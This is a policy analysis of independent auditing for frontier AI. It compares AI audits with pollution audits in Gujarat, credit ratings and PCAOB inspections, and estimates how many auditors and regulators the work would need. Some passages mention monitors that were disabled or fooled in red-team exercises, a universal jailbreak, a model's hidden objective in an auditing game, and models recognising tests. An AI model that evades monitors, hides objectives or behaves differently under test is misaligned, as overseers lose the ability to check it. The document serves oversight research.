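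Hiring a second auditor helps if the two make different mistakes. When every flaw is visible and the auditors' errors are independent, a second clean result reduces the risk from 3% to less than 1%. In the table's second row, where 40 of the 100 flaws are invisible to both auditors, it reduces the risk only from 6% to about 5%. Neither auditor could have caught most of the remaining flawed models except by luck. A developer that wanted reassurance about its biology test would do better to have one auditor write new questions and the other retrain and retest the model than to have both run the same kind of test.

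## What auditing in other industries shows

Unlike the investigators in the auditing games, most auditors are chosen and paid by the company they examine, which wants a clean result. Nobody appears to have tested how much this distorts audits of AI developers, but economists have tested it in audits of factories.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. In the part of the scheme that the economists studied, the plant hires a private firm. The firm's staff visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the plant and the state regulator. On paper the rules are strict. Auditors must renew their certification every two years, may not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and can lose their certification for a false report.

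*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors filed many false reports. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000, so some auditors were presumably making up readings instead of taking them.

For the 2009 and 2010 audits, the researchers and the regulator changed the system for about half of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked that half at random and left the rest under the old rules for comparison.

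Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant could neither choose a lenient one nor dismiss a strict one. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these "back-checks". The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

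Towards the end of the study, the researchers back-checked plants in both groups. Under the old rules, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For particles in chimney gases, they reported that 93% of plants complied, while the back-checks found 59% over the limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they would look plausible.

Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. They reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules than at those under the old ones, so the improvement didn't come from more honest firms joining the scheme.

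About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also lower at the plants with the new rules, by a modest 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the fall came from water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This is probably because the regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their power in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest audits changed behaviour mainly where a bad result was likely to bring a serious penalty. An honest adverse opinion on an AI model could likewise achieve little in California, where no regulator has to act on it.

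#### Why the four changes are hard to separate

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together because they had too few plants to test each one alone. They have some evidence that paying for accuracy helped. Reported pollution had been falling, but it jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began. However, the bonuses began at the same time for every plant under the new rules, so something else that happened that year could have contributed to the jump.

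The changes probably also depended on one another. If nobody checked the readings, an auditor could take a higher fee and keep inventing them. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still help an auditor win work, even with back-checks. Random assignment would not help much if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements. Although the experiment is good evidence for the whole package, it is therefore weak evidence for any one part, such as paying AI auditors from a central fund while developers still choose them.

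The study also lasted only two years. The researchers acknowledge that the back-checkers might eventually have started colluding with the auditors. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 of benefits.

### Credit ratings before 2008

A credit rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay. Keller Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* describes how agencies' ratings failed to match the real risks before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans and paid agencies to rate the bundles. If an agency's analyst thought a bundle didn't deserve AAA, the highest grade, the bank could go to a more compliant agency. The agencies had government certification, but they stood to lose customers immediately by being strict, and any penalty for being lenient was years away.

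This history alone does not prove that client pressure caused the errors, since an independent agency could also have misjudged the housing market. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that help distinguish these explanations. In 2011 Griffin and Tang compared two teams inside one agency. The team that monitored existing ratings of loan bundles was more accurate than the more commercially minded team that issued them, and the gap between the two predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and one by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Client pressure would produce both patterns, but unlike the Gujarat researchers, neither pair could assign the payment method at random.

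### What inspections of financial auditors measure

Listed companies in the United States also pay the accountants who audit them. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects a sample of the largest firms' audits every year and publishes how many had serious deficiencies. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports the latest figures, released in August.

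| Firm | Deficient in 2023 | Deficient in 2024 | Deficient in 2025 | Audits inspected in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% | 64 |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% | 64 |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% | 64 |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% | 64 |
| All of these "Big Four" | 26% | 20% | 8% | 256 |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% | 27 |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% | 29 |

A deficiency in this table means that the auditor signed its opinion without enough appropriate evidence to support it. In its report on Deloitte, the PCAOB (2026) notes that a deficiency does not necessarily mean the company's accounts are wrong. If an auditor accepts a company's stock count without checking the warehouse, the audit is deficient even if all the stock is there. Similarly, an auditor who endorsed the bioweapon claim without finding out which version of the model the staff had tested would have done deficient work,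 whether or not the claim was true.

These rates are therefore not error rates, and they don't represent all audits, because the PCAOB selects audits largely by risk. That probably makes the rates higher than in a random sample. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), a statement from the audit industry's own association, cautions that the reports are not a comprehensive assessment of a firm. Some other parts of the market look worse than the Big Four. Inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

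Clients pay all six firms in the table, so the inspections can't isolate the effect of client payment. The wide range between firms suggests that the quality of work can vary a lot even when clients pay, though differences between the firms' clients could explain some of the variation.

#### Better audits or a softer inspector?

Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* puts the Big Four's rate at 12% in 2020, before it rose to 26% in 2022. EY attributes its own recent improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

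CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) is sceptical about the latest fall, from 20% to 8%. Its author puts the odds that chance alone explains the fall at about 1 in 14,000, so either the audits improved sharply or the inspections changed. Under the Trump administration, the SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. The four inspection reports were also dated over a span of nine weeks, whereas the previous year's all had the same date, possibly because some firms contested their draft findings and got the board to remove them. The author admits that this explanation is speculation, because the law keeps the process confidential.

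Brundage and colleagues modelled their "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI on the PCAOB. If it reported that audits were improving, the public would have the same difficulty telling whether the auditors had become better or their overseer more lenient.

#### Small fines

Scholl cites the $745,000 fine on the accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, as an example of a weak penalty. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that the PCAOB's fines fell by half in 2025, to around $17.6 million, and that the board brought 37 disciplinary actions. The average was less than $500,000 per action.

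Suppose an auditor can earn $1 million by keeping a client happy, with a one in ten chance of a fine as large as the one FTX's accountants received. The expected fine is $74,500, so the auditor would profit from being lenient. Losing its reputation could cost it much more. Arthur Andersen's clients abandoned it after the collapse of Enron, an energy company it had audited. But Scholl notes that governments have deliberately avoided destroying other large accounting firms, because too few would remain. If only a handful of AI auditors were qualified, a regulator would have the same reason to avoid destroying one.

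### The dispute over competing verifiers

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one and switch. Gillian Hadfield, a law and AI scholar at Johns Hopkins University, was one of the outside experts behind California's November recommendations. Jack Clark works at Anthropic, which would be a customer in such a market.

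In one example, the government wants to reduce the risk that frontier models help people make biological weapons. A licensing agency made up of experts would examine each testing company and decide whether its methods justify "high confidence" that attackers could not misuse a model in this way. The experts would start with that general principle and develop more specific requirements as they learned from the companies' work.

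Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes a voluntary version of the plan and takes no donations from corporations, including frontier developers. In Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, developers who opt in receive a trusted signal and more legal clarity. Fathom mainly argues that government can't keep pace with AI and that companies can't be trusted to grade themselves, while competing specialists would have a commercial reason to invent better tests. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, add that groups such as METR and Apollo Research already have much of the expertise but lack a system that requires and rewards independent evaluation.

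Scholl, an independent policy analyst, replies that the verifiers would do the minimum the government requires and compete for clients on speed and cost. He expects some customers of AI companies to be satisfied with lax verification, because they would benefit from the product while other people bore much of the risk. Building buyers, by contrast, usually want strict fire codes because they don't want their own property to burn down.

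#### Would a licence keep verifiers honest?

Hadfield and Clark expect private regulators to compete on cost and efficiency but not on quality, because any that failed to achieve the outcomes the government sets could lose its licence. Gujarat's auditors could also lose their certificates for filing false reports, but many did so anyway because hardly anyone checked. The rating agencies inflated grades too, despite being certified by the government. A licence seems to restrain auditors only if someone can tell when they are wrong and is willing to act.

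Hadfield and Clark ask for more than Gujarat had. They want governments to build the technical skill to audit the private regulators, and to make the threat of losing a licence realistic. The need for technical skill weakens their case somewhat, because a government that can't keep up with the technology may also fail to recognize a lenient verifier. But checking a sample takes far less work than doing every audit. In Gujarat, back-checks of a fifth of the readings, along with the other changes, prevented most of the false reports.

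Freedman and Hadfield also point out that aircraft makers, drug companies and listed companies don't make the final judgment on their own safety or accounts. Only the auditing of listed companies closely resembles their proposal, since government agencies approve aircraft and drugs. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine auditing systems and found that public bodies tended to be more involved where risks were severe or uncertain, information was sensitive and a few companies dominated the industry. They recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests of AI models and leave much of the checking of governance and security to private auditors under public oversight. Their study describes what governments have chosen to do and doesn't measure which systems work best.

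#### Does a market always reward leniency?

Scholl is right about Gujarat's original market, where plants could buy a favourable report for less than an honest one cost. But the same audit firms reported more truthfully when the experiment changed their incentives, which shows that private auditors can do much better. Those changes took away the plants' choice of auditor, though, and that choice is central to Hadfield and Clark's plan.

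Scholl objects that random assignment would destroy the competition that is supposed to drive innovation. Bonuses like those in Gujarat could partly answer this objection by making auditors compete on accuracy instead of for clients. A state could also assign more work to the most accurate auditors. However, the auditors in Gujarat didn't need a new way to measure smoke, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether assigned auditors would invent better tests. There is also little evidence that competing auditors would do so. EY's investment is one example, but EY knew that inspectors would examine its work every year and publish the results.

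Scholl quotes Freedman as arguing that independent verifiers could "insulate the facts" from political choices, and replies that the evidence for vaccines has not kept them out of politics. Whatever explains the fall in deficiencies, the changes at the PCAOB support Scholl here, because a new administration was able to replace most of the people who oversee the auditors.

### Proposed remedies

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank in Washington, wants companies and governments to pool money for evaluators so that developers no longer pay them directly. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed the idea. Pooled funding would stop a developer from punishing an auditor by withholding its fee, but the auditor would still depend on the developer for access, as METR does even though it refuses payment for its assessments. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan,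 the California legislator behind AB 1405, says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in".

California's November report suggested considering state assignment of auditors. The best evidence for this comes from Gujarat, though an assigned AI auditor would also need guaranteed access to the developer. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn a client's affairs. That probably applies to AI, since the Hugging Face investigators discovered the falsified transcripts only on their third visit.

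Banks could choose from several rating agencies, and this made the ratings worse because a bank needed only one favourable rating. September's open letter calls for each AI developer to admit several evaluators. This would be a better safeguard if the developer couldn't suppress an unwelcome report.

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes mandatory liability insurance. An insurer could lose money if it underestimated a model's risk, so it would have a reason to examine the developer carefully. This would work best for harms that are common enough to price. Insurers have no record of AI-enabled biological attacks from which to calculate a premium, and the damage from one could exceed what an insurer could pay. Freedman and Hadfield argue that insurers can't assess catastrophic AI risks without trusted outside verification, so insurance would probably supplement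 auditors more than replace them, though the insurer, rather than the developer, could choose the auditor.

Siegel-Singh also wants evaluators to share their results so that others can judge the quality of the work. That would expose careless reasoning, though an auditor could still leave out an inconvenient test. Gujarat's back-checks went further because the engineers repeated the measurements. A government institute could similarly rerun a random fifth of an AI auditor's tests without telling the auditor in advance which ones. For biology tests, it could keep the questions secret and publish only how well the results matched.

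All these remedies aim to make auditors more honest or careful, but the developer may still not want to learn about its problems. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organizations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy a law. Assessors may then struggle to get the cooperation they need for deeper changes.

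### Where the comparison breaks down

In Gujarat, back-checkers measured the same pollutants as the auditors, in the same places and with the same procedures. Pollution varies from day to day, but a consistent gap between the two sets of readings was good evidence of false reporting. Financial auditors have detailed accounting standards, and investors can eventually compare a rating agency's grades with which borrowers repaid.

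Two honest AI auditors can get very different scores from the same model if one is better at eliciting its abilities. In the invented biology test from earlier, the model scored 27% with a weak setup and 60% with a good one. If an auditor reported 60% and a back-checker using the weak setup got 27%, a Gujarat-style bonus scheme would pay the auditor less for being right. Before using such a scheme, regulators would need an agreed way to run the test.

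Outcomes aren't much of a check either. In another of Hadfield and Clark's examples, self-driving cars, a government can judge the companies' regulators by comparing accident rates, but biological attacks are too rare for such a comparison.

A plant also knew when the auditor was coming, so it could clean up its emissions for that day. Surprise audits reduce this problem at plants. They help less with a model that can recognize a test from its contents, but they would still make it harder for the developer to prepare a special version for the audit.

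Gujarat had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms. An audit team there could take up to 15 plants a year, so a fully booked team that lost one client lost about 7% of its work. An AI auditor with three frontier developers as clients would lose a third of its work if one left, so it would have a much stronger reason to avoid offending any of them. Having so few clients also makes lenient auditors harder to spot. The PCAOB can inspect 64 audits at one firm in a year, but an AI auditor might complete only five. Even if each audit had a 20% chance of being deficient, there would be about a one in three chance that all five were free of deficiencies (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

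## Whether there are enough auditors and regulators

Large accounting firms could probably find the staff for the yearly compliance audit that Illinois will require. Far fewer auditors can judge whether a safety claim is true. A few small organizations do most of that work, and METR, the busiest of them, has fewer than 50 full-time staff.

### Who does the work now

CNBC (2026) took that headcount from METR's website in October. METR lists 25 technical staff and seven in operations, in addition to its leaders and policy staff. An older METR job advert, *Senior Software Engineer*, put the whole team at about 20.

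METR's income has grown faster than its staff. In August 2026 it announced that donors had committed about $71 million over the previous six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. The two figures are not quite comparable, because donors may pay a commitment over several years. The money will also pay for research into what AI agents can do, so only part of it will fund more audits.

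Most of METR's assessments concern Anthropic and OpenAI. METR's *Updates* lists eight evaluations and reviews of single developers between March and early November 2026, six about Anthropic and two about OpenAI. METR also published the Hugging Face investigation and a risk report that covered Google and Meta.

Apollo Research became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission, in January 2026. Apollo Research (2026) said that a nonprofit would struggle to meet growing demand for its evaluations. It named the investors in its first funding round but not the amount. Part of the new money pays for a product that monitors coding agents, so some of Apollo's growth will not add assessors. *Apollo Update May 2026* (Apollo Research, 2026) advertised jobs on the product team in San Francisco and London. If a developer bought the product, California's AB 1405 would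 stop Apollo from auditing that developer's monitoring, because auditors may not evaluate their own work.

| Organization | Role | Size |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Tests models, reviews developers' risk reports, investigates incidents | Fewer than 50 staff; about $71 million in commitments in six months |
| Apollo Research | Tests models for scheming; sells a monitoring product | Six people on its OpenAI assessment |
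| FAR.AI | Tests models, for instance for manipulation | Over $30 million in commitments in 2025 |
| Faculty, part of Accenture | Tests safeguards and model behaviour inside Anthropic | Part of a large consulting firm |
| Vals AI | Builds tests of how well models do industry-specific work | About 30 staff, up from eight; $40 million raised in August 2026 |
| AVERI | Researches and promotes audit standards; does not sell audits | Budget for 14 staff |

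CNBC counts Transluce, which is assessing OpenAI's tests of model behaviour, among the same small groups. Vals AI's growth shows that investors will fund AI testing, but a test of how well a model handles legal or financial work reveals little about whether it could help someone make bioweapons.

AVERI's funding also adds few auditors directly. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, enough for 14 staff over two years. Brundage told Kahn that AVERI was a think tank and did not intend to conduct audits itself. Brundage expected accounting and testing firms, or new startups, to do that.

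James and Chase Malackowski, who run an AI assurance company, argue in The Korea Times that neither accounting firms nor AI evaluation groups are ready for the Illinois audits. The law requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which accounting firms know well, and to have experience with experts in frontier-model safety, whom those firms would have to recruit. Evaluation groups have the experts but mostly test models and rarely sign formal opinions on compliance. The Malackowskis also suggest that research ties to developers would disqualify many of these groups. That goes too far, because by their own account the law bars a shared financial interest, which a research partnership need not involve. They would also gain from the new profession they call for. They still seem right that neither group is ready, which suggests that accounting firms and evaluation groups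 will have to work together.

### How many people the work would take

Apollo's assessment at OpenAI uses six people for four months. If five developers each had three such assessments a year, the work would occupy a permanent team of six at each developer, or 30 people working full time.

Thirty people would cover only one group of risks, and that is slightly more than METR's whole listed technical staff. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four groups: misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. The total staff needed depends heavily on what else an audit programme includes.

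| Assumptions for five developers | Assessments a year | Full-time people |
|---|---|---|
| Two people for three weeks, three times a year | 15 | About 2 |
| Six people for four months, once a year | 5 | 10 |
| Six people for four months, three times a year | 15 | 30 |
| The same, for four groups of risks | 60 | 120 |
| The same, with a quarter of staff time going to leave, training and research | 60 | 160 |
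| The same, with a second independent team on every question | 120 | 320 |

The top row is based on the scale of an exercise in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring. A single METR researcher did similar work inside Anthropic in early 2026 and, according to METR, disabled or fooled the existing monitors "with modest effort". Small teams can therefore find important flaws when the question is narrow. But Apollo argues on its blog that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells the deeper kind of assessment, but the argument is supported by the fact that the attack involved a model OpenAI never meant to release.

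Even with enough people, a four-month assessment is slow compared with the pace of releases. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol in the summer, GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Apollo Research's team could see two new models appear before it finished. A full assessment of every release would need overlapping teams, totalling 60 people for one group of risks if each developer released six models a year. It would make more sense to spend the four months on things that change slowly, such as how a company monitors its models, and to run short tests on each release. Apollo already works at both speeds. In a job advert from around the end of 2025, it described running evaluation campaigns "every couple of weeks" on models from the major developers.

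Funding may be a smaller obstacle than finding enough people. AVERI's budget is about $464,000 per person per year. At that rate, 160 people would cost about $74 million a year, close to what METR raised in six months. A team paid at METR's highest rates would cost more, but the total would still be small compared with developers' spending.

### People, pay and conflicting ties

METR's *Careers* page describes its base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs", and its job advert *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* offers $286,000 to $503,000. But developers can also offer shares that may become very valuable, which METR, as a nonprofit, can't match. Kahn reports that the few people with both technical and governance skills often leave for the companies they would have audited.

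Independence rules further reduce the number of eligible auditors. People who understand how a frontier model is trained often learned this while working at a developer, and may still hold its shares. AB 1405 requires them to wait a year before auditing work they were responsible for there. The rule is reasonable, but in such a small field it can exclude several of the best candidates for an audit.

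One assessor may also hire people away from another. Ryan Greenblatt was at Redwood Research when he investigated the Hugging Face attack, and METR now lists him among its technical staff.

Brundage suggested to Kahn that auditors form "dream teams", with people from an audit firm, a cybersecurity firm, a safety nonprofit and perhaps a university. For the bioweapon claim, an accountant could check the approval records while a virologist judged the questions. This lets the scarce experts cover more audits, although each team still needs someone who knows how to bring out a model's full ability.

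Funding can create ties too. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it accepts donations from the AI Security Institute (AISI) and has a small technical contract with the EU AI Office. AISI intends to have METR review its July incident, so METR would be examining one of its donors. FAR.AI's principal supporters include the AI Safety Fund, which the developers' association supports, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. None of these ties shows that an assessment was biased, but a strict rule against all of them would leave very few experienced assessors.

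### Computing power, secure access and time

The Hugging Face investigators had about $400,000 in free model credits. If each of the 15 assessments in the basic calculation used as much, the credits would cost $6 million a year, less than half the cost of the 30 people. Auditors could probably raise that. Getting access to an unreleased model is harder, because even a well-funded auditor depends on the developer to provide it, at whatever speed the developer chooses.

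Assessors also have to protect what developers show them. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models, and attackers later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information. An organization holding several developers' secrets would be a more attractive target, and a small one has to pay for strong security out of a small budget.

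Some new methods let developers and evaluators reveal less to each other. MINT Research describes *Double Blind Evals*, a technical report by Andrew Trask of the nonprofit OpenMined and 29 others on the Google DeepMind pilot in which the company could not see the test questions. Trask and his co-authors knew of no case in which a developer had given an outside evaluator a frontier model's unencrypted weights so that the evaluator could keep a test secret. The pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the fastest and cheapest model in its family, so it does not show how well the method would work for long tests of a leading model.

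Assessors will need longer to find a problem if employees are afraid to point them to it, even when the contract allows interviews. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reported that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

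Even a well-funded government institute can run out of time to test a model before release. When AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, it took six hours of expert work to find a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets past a model's refusals across many requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not properly test the final version to confirm this. More auditors would not have helped unless OpenAI had given them a working final version early enough or delayed the release.

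### How much AI agents can take over

AI agents already let small teams examine far more material than they could read. Three people could not have searched the Hugging Face transcripts without them. But Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", as Mother Jones reports. In Anthropic's auditing game, agents missed the hidden objective more often than they found it, though newer models would probably do better.

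The saving depends on how long people take to check the agents' work. Suppose reading transcripts and running tests take up half of an assessment's 24 person-months, and agents cut those 12 person-months to 2.4. If people then need three person-months to check the results, the total falls to 17.4, and the programme that needed 30 people would need about 22. If checking took 9.6 person-months, the agents would save nothing.

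The other 12 person-months go to work that agents can't easily take over, such as negotiating access, interviewing staff and deciding what the evidence means. Shared software can help with the routine part. METR has released Hawk, its platform for running large numbers of evaluations, and at least one government unit may use it. But developers also use agents to build models faster, which gives auditors more to examine.

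### What the regulators can check

Auditors also need oversight. Stein and colleagues estimated in 2024 how many staff a government would need to audit advanced AI directly. They compared the number of public employees in nine oversight systems, including aircraft certification, medical software approval, audits of listed companies and nuclear plant cybersecurity. They then scaled the numbers to an American AI industry worth $25 billion.

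Stein and colleagues concluded that a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU could need hundreds of auditing staff if the risks stayed severe and a few companies kept dominating the market. They assumed that some audits would need up to a dozen people, twice the size of Apollo's team, to gather evidence about a single threat. They called these figures rough first approximations and noted that an industry's size is a poor predictor of how many audits it needs. The AI industry has also grown a great deal since they made these estimates.

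A government that leaves the audits to private firms needs fewer people. Back-checkers in Gujarat repeated a random fifth of pollution readings. If a government did the same with the 15 assessments in the basic calculation, it would repeat three a year, which would take six full-time people, or 24 for all four groups of risks. They would have to be as skilled as the auditors, and the government would compete with auditors and developers to hire them. At the US Food and Drug Administration, which assesses complex products directly, more than 70% of the staff on audit teams are technical specialists.

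| Public body | How it could check an auditor | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California Government Operations Agency | Examine applicants' methods, investigate complaints, suspend weak auditors | Has published recommendations; the criteria for IVOs are due in May 2027 |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Compare developers' incident reports with earlier clean audits | Helped write the recommendations; no audits under the new laws to compare |
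| Illinois Attorney General and the responsible state agency | Question weak or heavily redacted audit reports | The audit requirement starts in 2028 |
| EU AI Office | Judge evaluators' qualifications, read their reports, repeat their tests | Has had enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Repeat auditors' tests, if the government gave it that job | Tests models; does not supervise auditors |
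| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | The same | Tests models; does not supervise auditors |

Few public figures show how many people at these bodies could judge an auditor's work, for example by repeating a biology test, and the best-known budgets date from when the bodies were new. The European Commission planned in 2024 for the AI Office to have more than 140 staff, but that total included lawyers, economists and administrators, and the office was meant to promote AI as well as regulate it. Britain gave AISI's predecessor £100 million in 2023, and the US Congress allowed up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in 2024.

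Wiblin says California's legislature still has to fund the agencies that would write the standards, license the evaluators and act on their findings. He expects dozens of new jobs as the legislation advances, and says hiring should start immediately because it takes time. The Agency's first task, writing the criteria for IVOs, requires fewer people than repeating audits, but at least one of them must be able to tell a good biology test from a bad one.

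The EU AI Office has the strongest legal powers but seems short of technical staff. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs donations, said before the August deadline that the Office lacked the capacity to enforce its standards. It recommended $500,000 for FAR.AI, partly to develop tests of manipulation for a consortium working with the Office, and $200,000 for Apart Research to run similar tests. Founders Pledge was raising money for these grants, so it had a reason to stress the shortage. The Office's contract with METR also suggests it relies on outsiders for some of its expertise. That is a sensible way to start, but METR could end up advising the Office on how to judge assessments, including some that METR carries out itself.

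California and Illinois have some authority to check audits but little experience of testing frontier models. CAISI and AISI have more practical experience, but OpenAI described its agreements with both institutes as voluntary, and neither can demand an auditor's records. The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, license auditors. Until a law of that kind passes, the two institutes will mostly lack the authority to check audits.

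Stein and colleagues suggest addressing this problem by following the example of industries such as aviation and the life sciences, where public bodies first learned from direct access to companies' information. That let them write more standardized guidance, and private auditors could then take over some of the work. California is trying to go straight to private auditors, but its own staff could still gain some of this experience by sitting in on the first audits.

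### Europe's medical device certifiers

The European Union's regulation of medical devices shows what can happen when a government raises standards for auditors faster than they can meet them. Manufacturers of all but the simplest devices need a certificate from a "notified body", usually a private firm that a national government has approved. In 2010, French inspectors discovered that the company PIP had filled breast implants with industrial silicone while holding a valid certificate. The scandal added to pressure for stricter rules, and a 2017 regulation required manufacturers to provide more clinical evidence and every notified body to apply for approval again.

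More than 50 bodies had certified devices under the old rules. When the new rules took effect in May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic, only about 20 had qualified. By October 2022, manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications, and the bodies had issued only 1,990 certificates. The number of qualified bodies had risen to 36 by January 2023. Nearly 23,000 certificates from the old system needed replacing, most of them by May 2024, and the bodies expected to have issued only about 7,000 new ones by then.

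Hospitals risked losing devices that worked well, so in March 2023 the EU moved the deadline to the end of 2027 for the riskier devices and the end of 2028 for the rest. A shortage of certifiers contributed to the problem, as did the many manufacturers that applied late or sent incomplete files. Still, the stricter rules could do little for safety until there were enough certifiers to apply them.

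Delay would be more dangerous for frontier AI than for the medical devices in the queue, because most of those devices had been in use for years and doctors knew something about how they performed. A new model has no such record, and its developer may replace it before an auditor becomes available.

A shortage of auditors would have different effects under each AI law. California's proposed licences could produce a queue like Europe's. Illinois has no licence, so a developer that can't get a good auditor can hire a worse one, and nobody would recognize that the audit was weak. Under the EU's Code of Practice, more developers could use the exception for those that cannot find a qualified evaluator.

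### Strict accreditation against supply

A hypothetical example shows the tradeoff in how strictly a regulator accredits auditors. Suppose developers make 60 safety claims a year, and six of them are false. With lenient accreditation, there are enough auditors to check all 60 claims, but they catch only 40% of the false ones. With strict accreditation, auditors catch 75% of the false claims they check, but there are only enough auditors to check 30 claims, chosen at random. The example assumes that auditors never flag a true claim as false.

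| Average result in a year | Lenient accreditation | Strict, and unaudited models may be released | Strict, and unaudited models must wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims caught | 2.4 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| False claims that get a clean report | 3.6 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| False claims released without an audit | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| True claims held up for lack of an auditor | 0 | 0 | 27 |

If developers may release models without an audit, the strict system catches slightly fewer false claims than the lenient one. But it gives far fewer false claims a clean report, so people know which models nobody has checked. Making unaudited models wait would stop many more false claims, but it would also delay 27 true ones, and the pressure to move the deadline would be strong.

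The strict system can catch more false claims with the same number of auditors if the regulator picks the riskiest claims to audit. If the regulator could tell which 30 claims were riskiest, and five of the six false ones were among them, strict auditors would catch 3.75 false claims on average. A claim about a new model that is much better at biology should therefore get an auditor before a claim about a small update.

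Accreditation could also set different standards for different kinds of work. Brundage and colleagues recommend tiers and specialty endorsements. An accounting firm could qualify to check whether a developer followed its framework without showing that it can test a model for bioweapon risk. The few organizations that can do such testing would have to meet a much higher standard. This would ease the shortage of auditors for work that accounting firms can do, but it would not increase the number of organizations able to test for bioweapon risk.

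New biology testers could learn on supervised audits like the one that earned Sensiba its accreditation, with an experienced assessor checking their tests. At first this would make the shortage worse, because supervising newcomers would leave METR or AISI less time for its own assessments.
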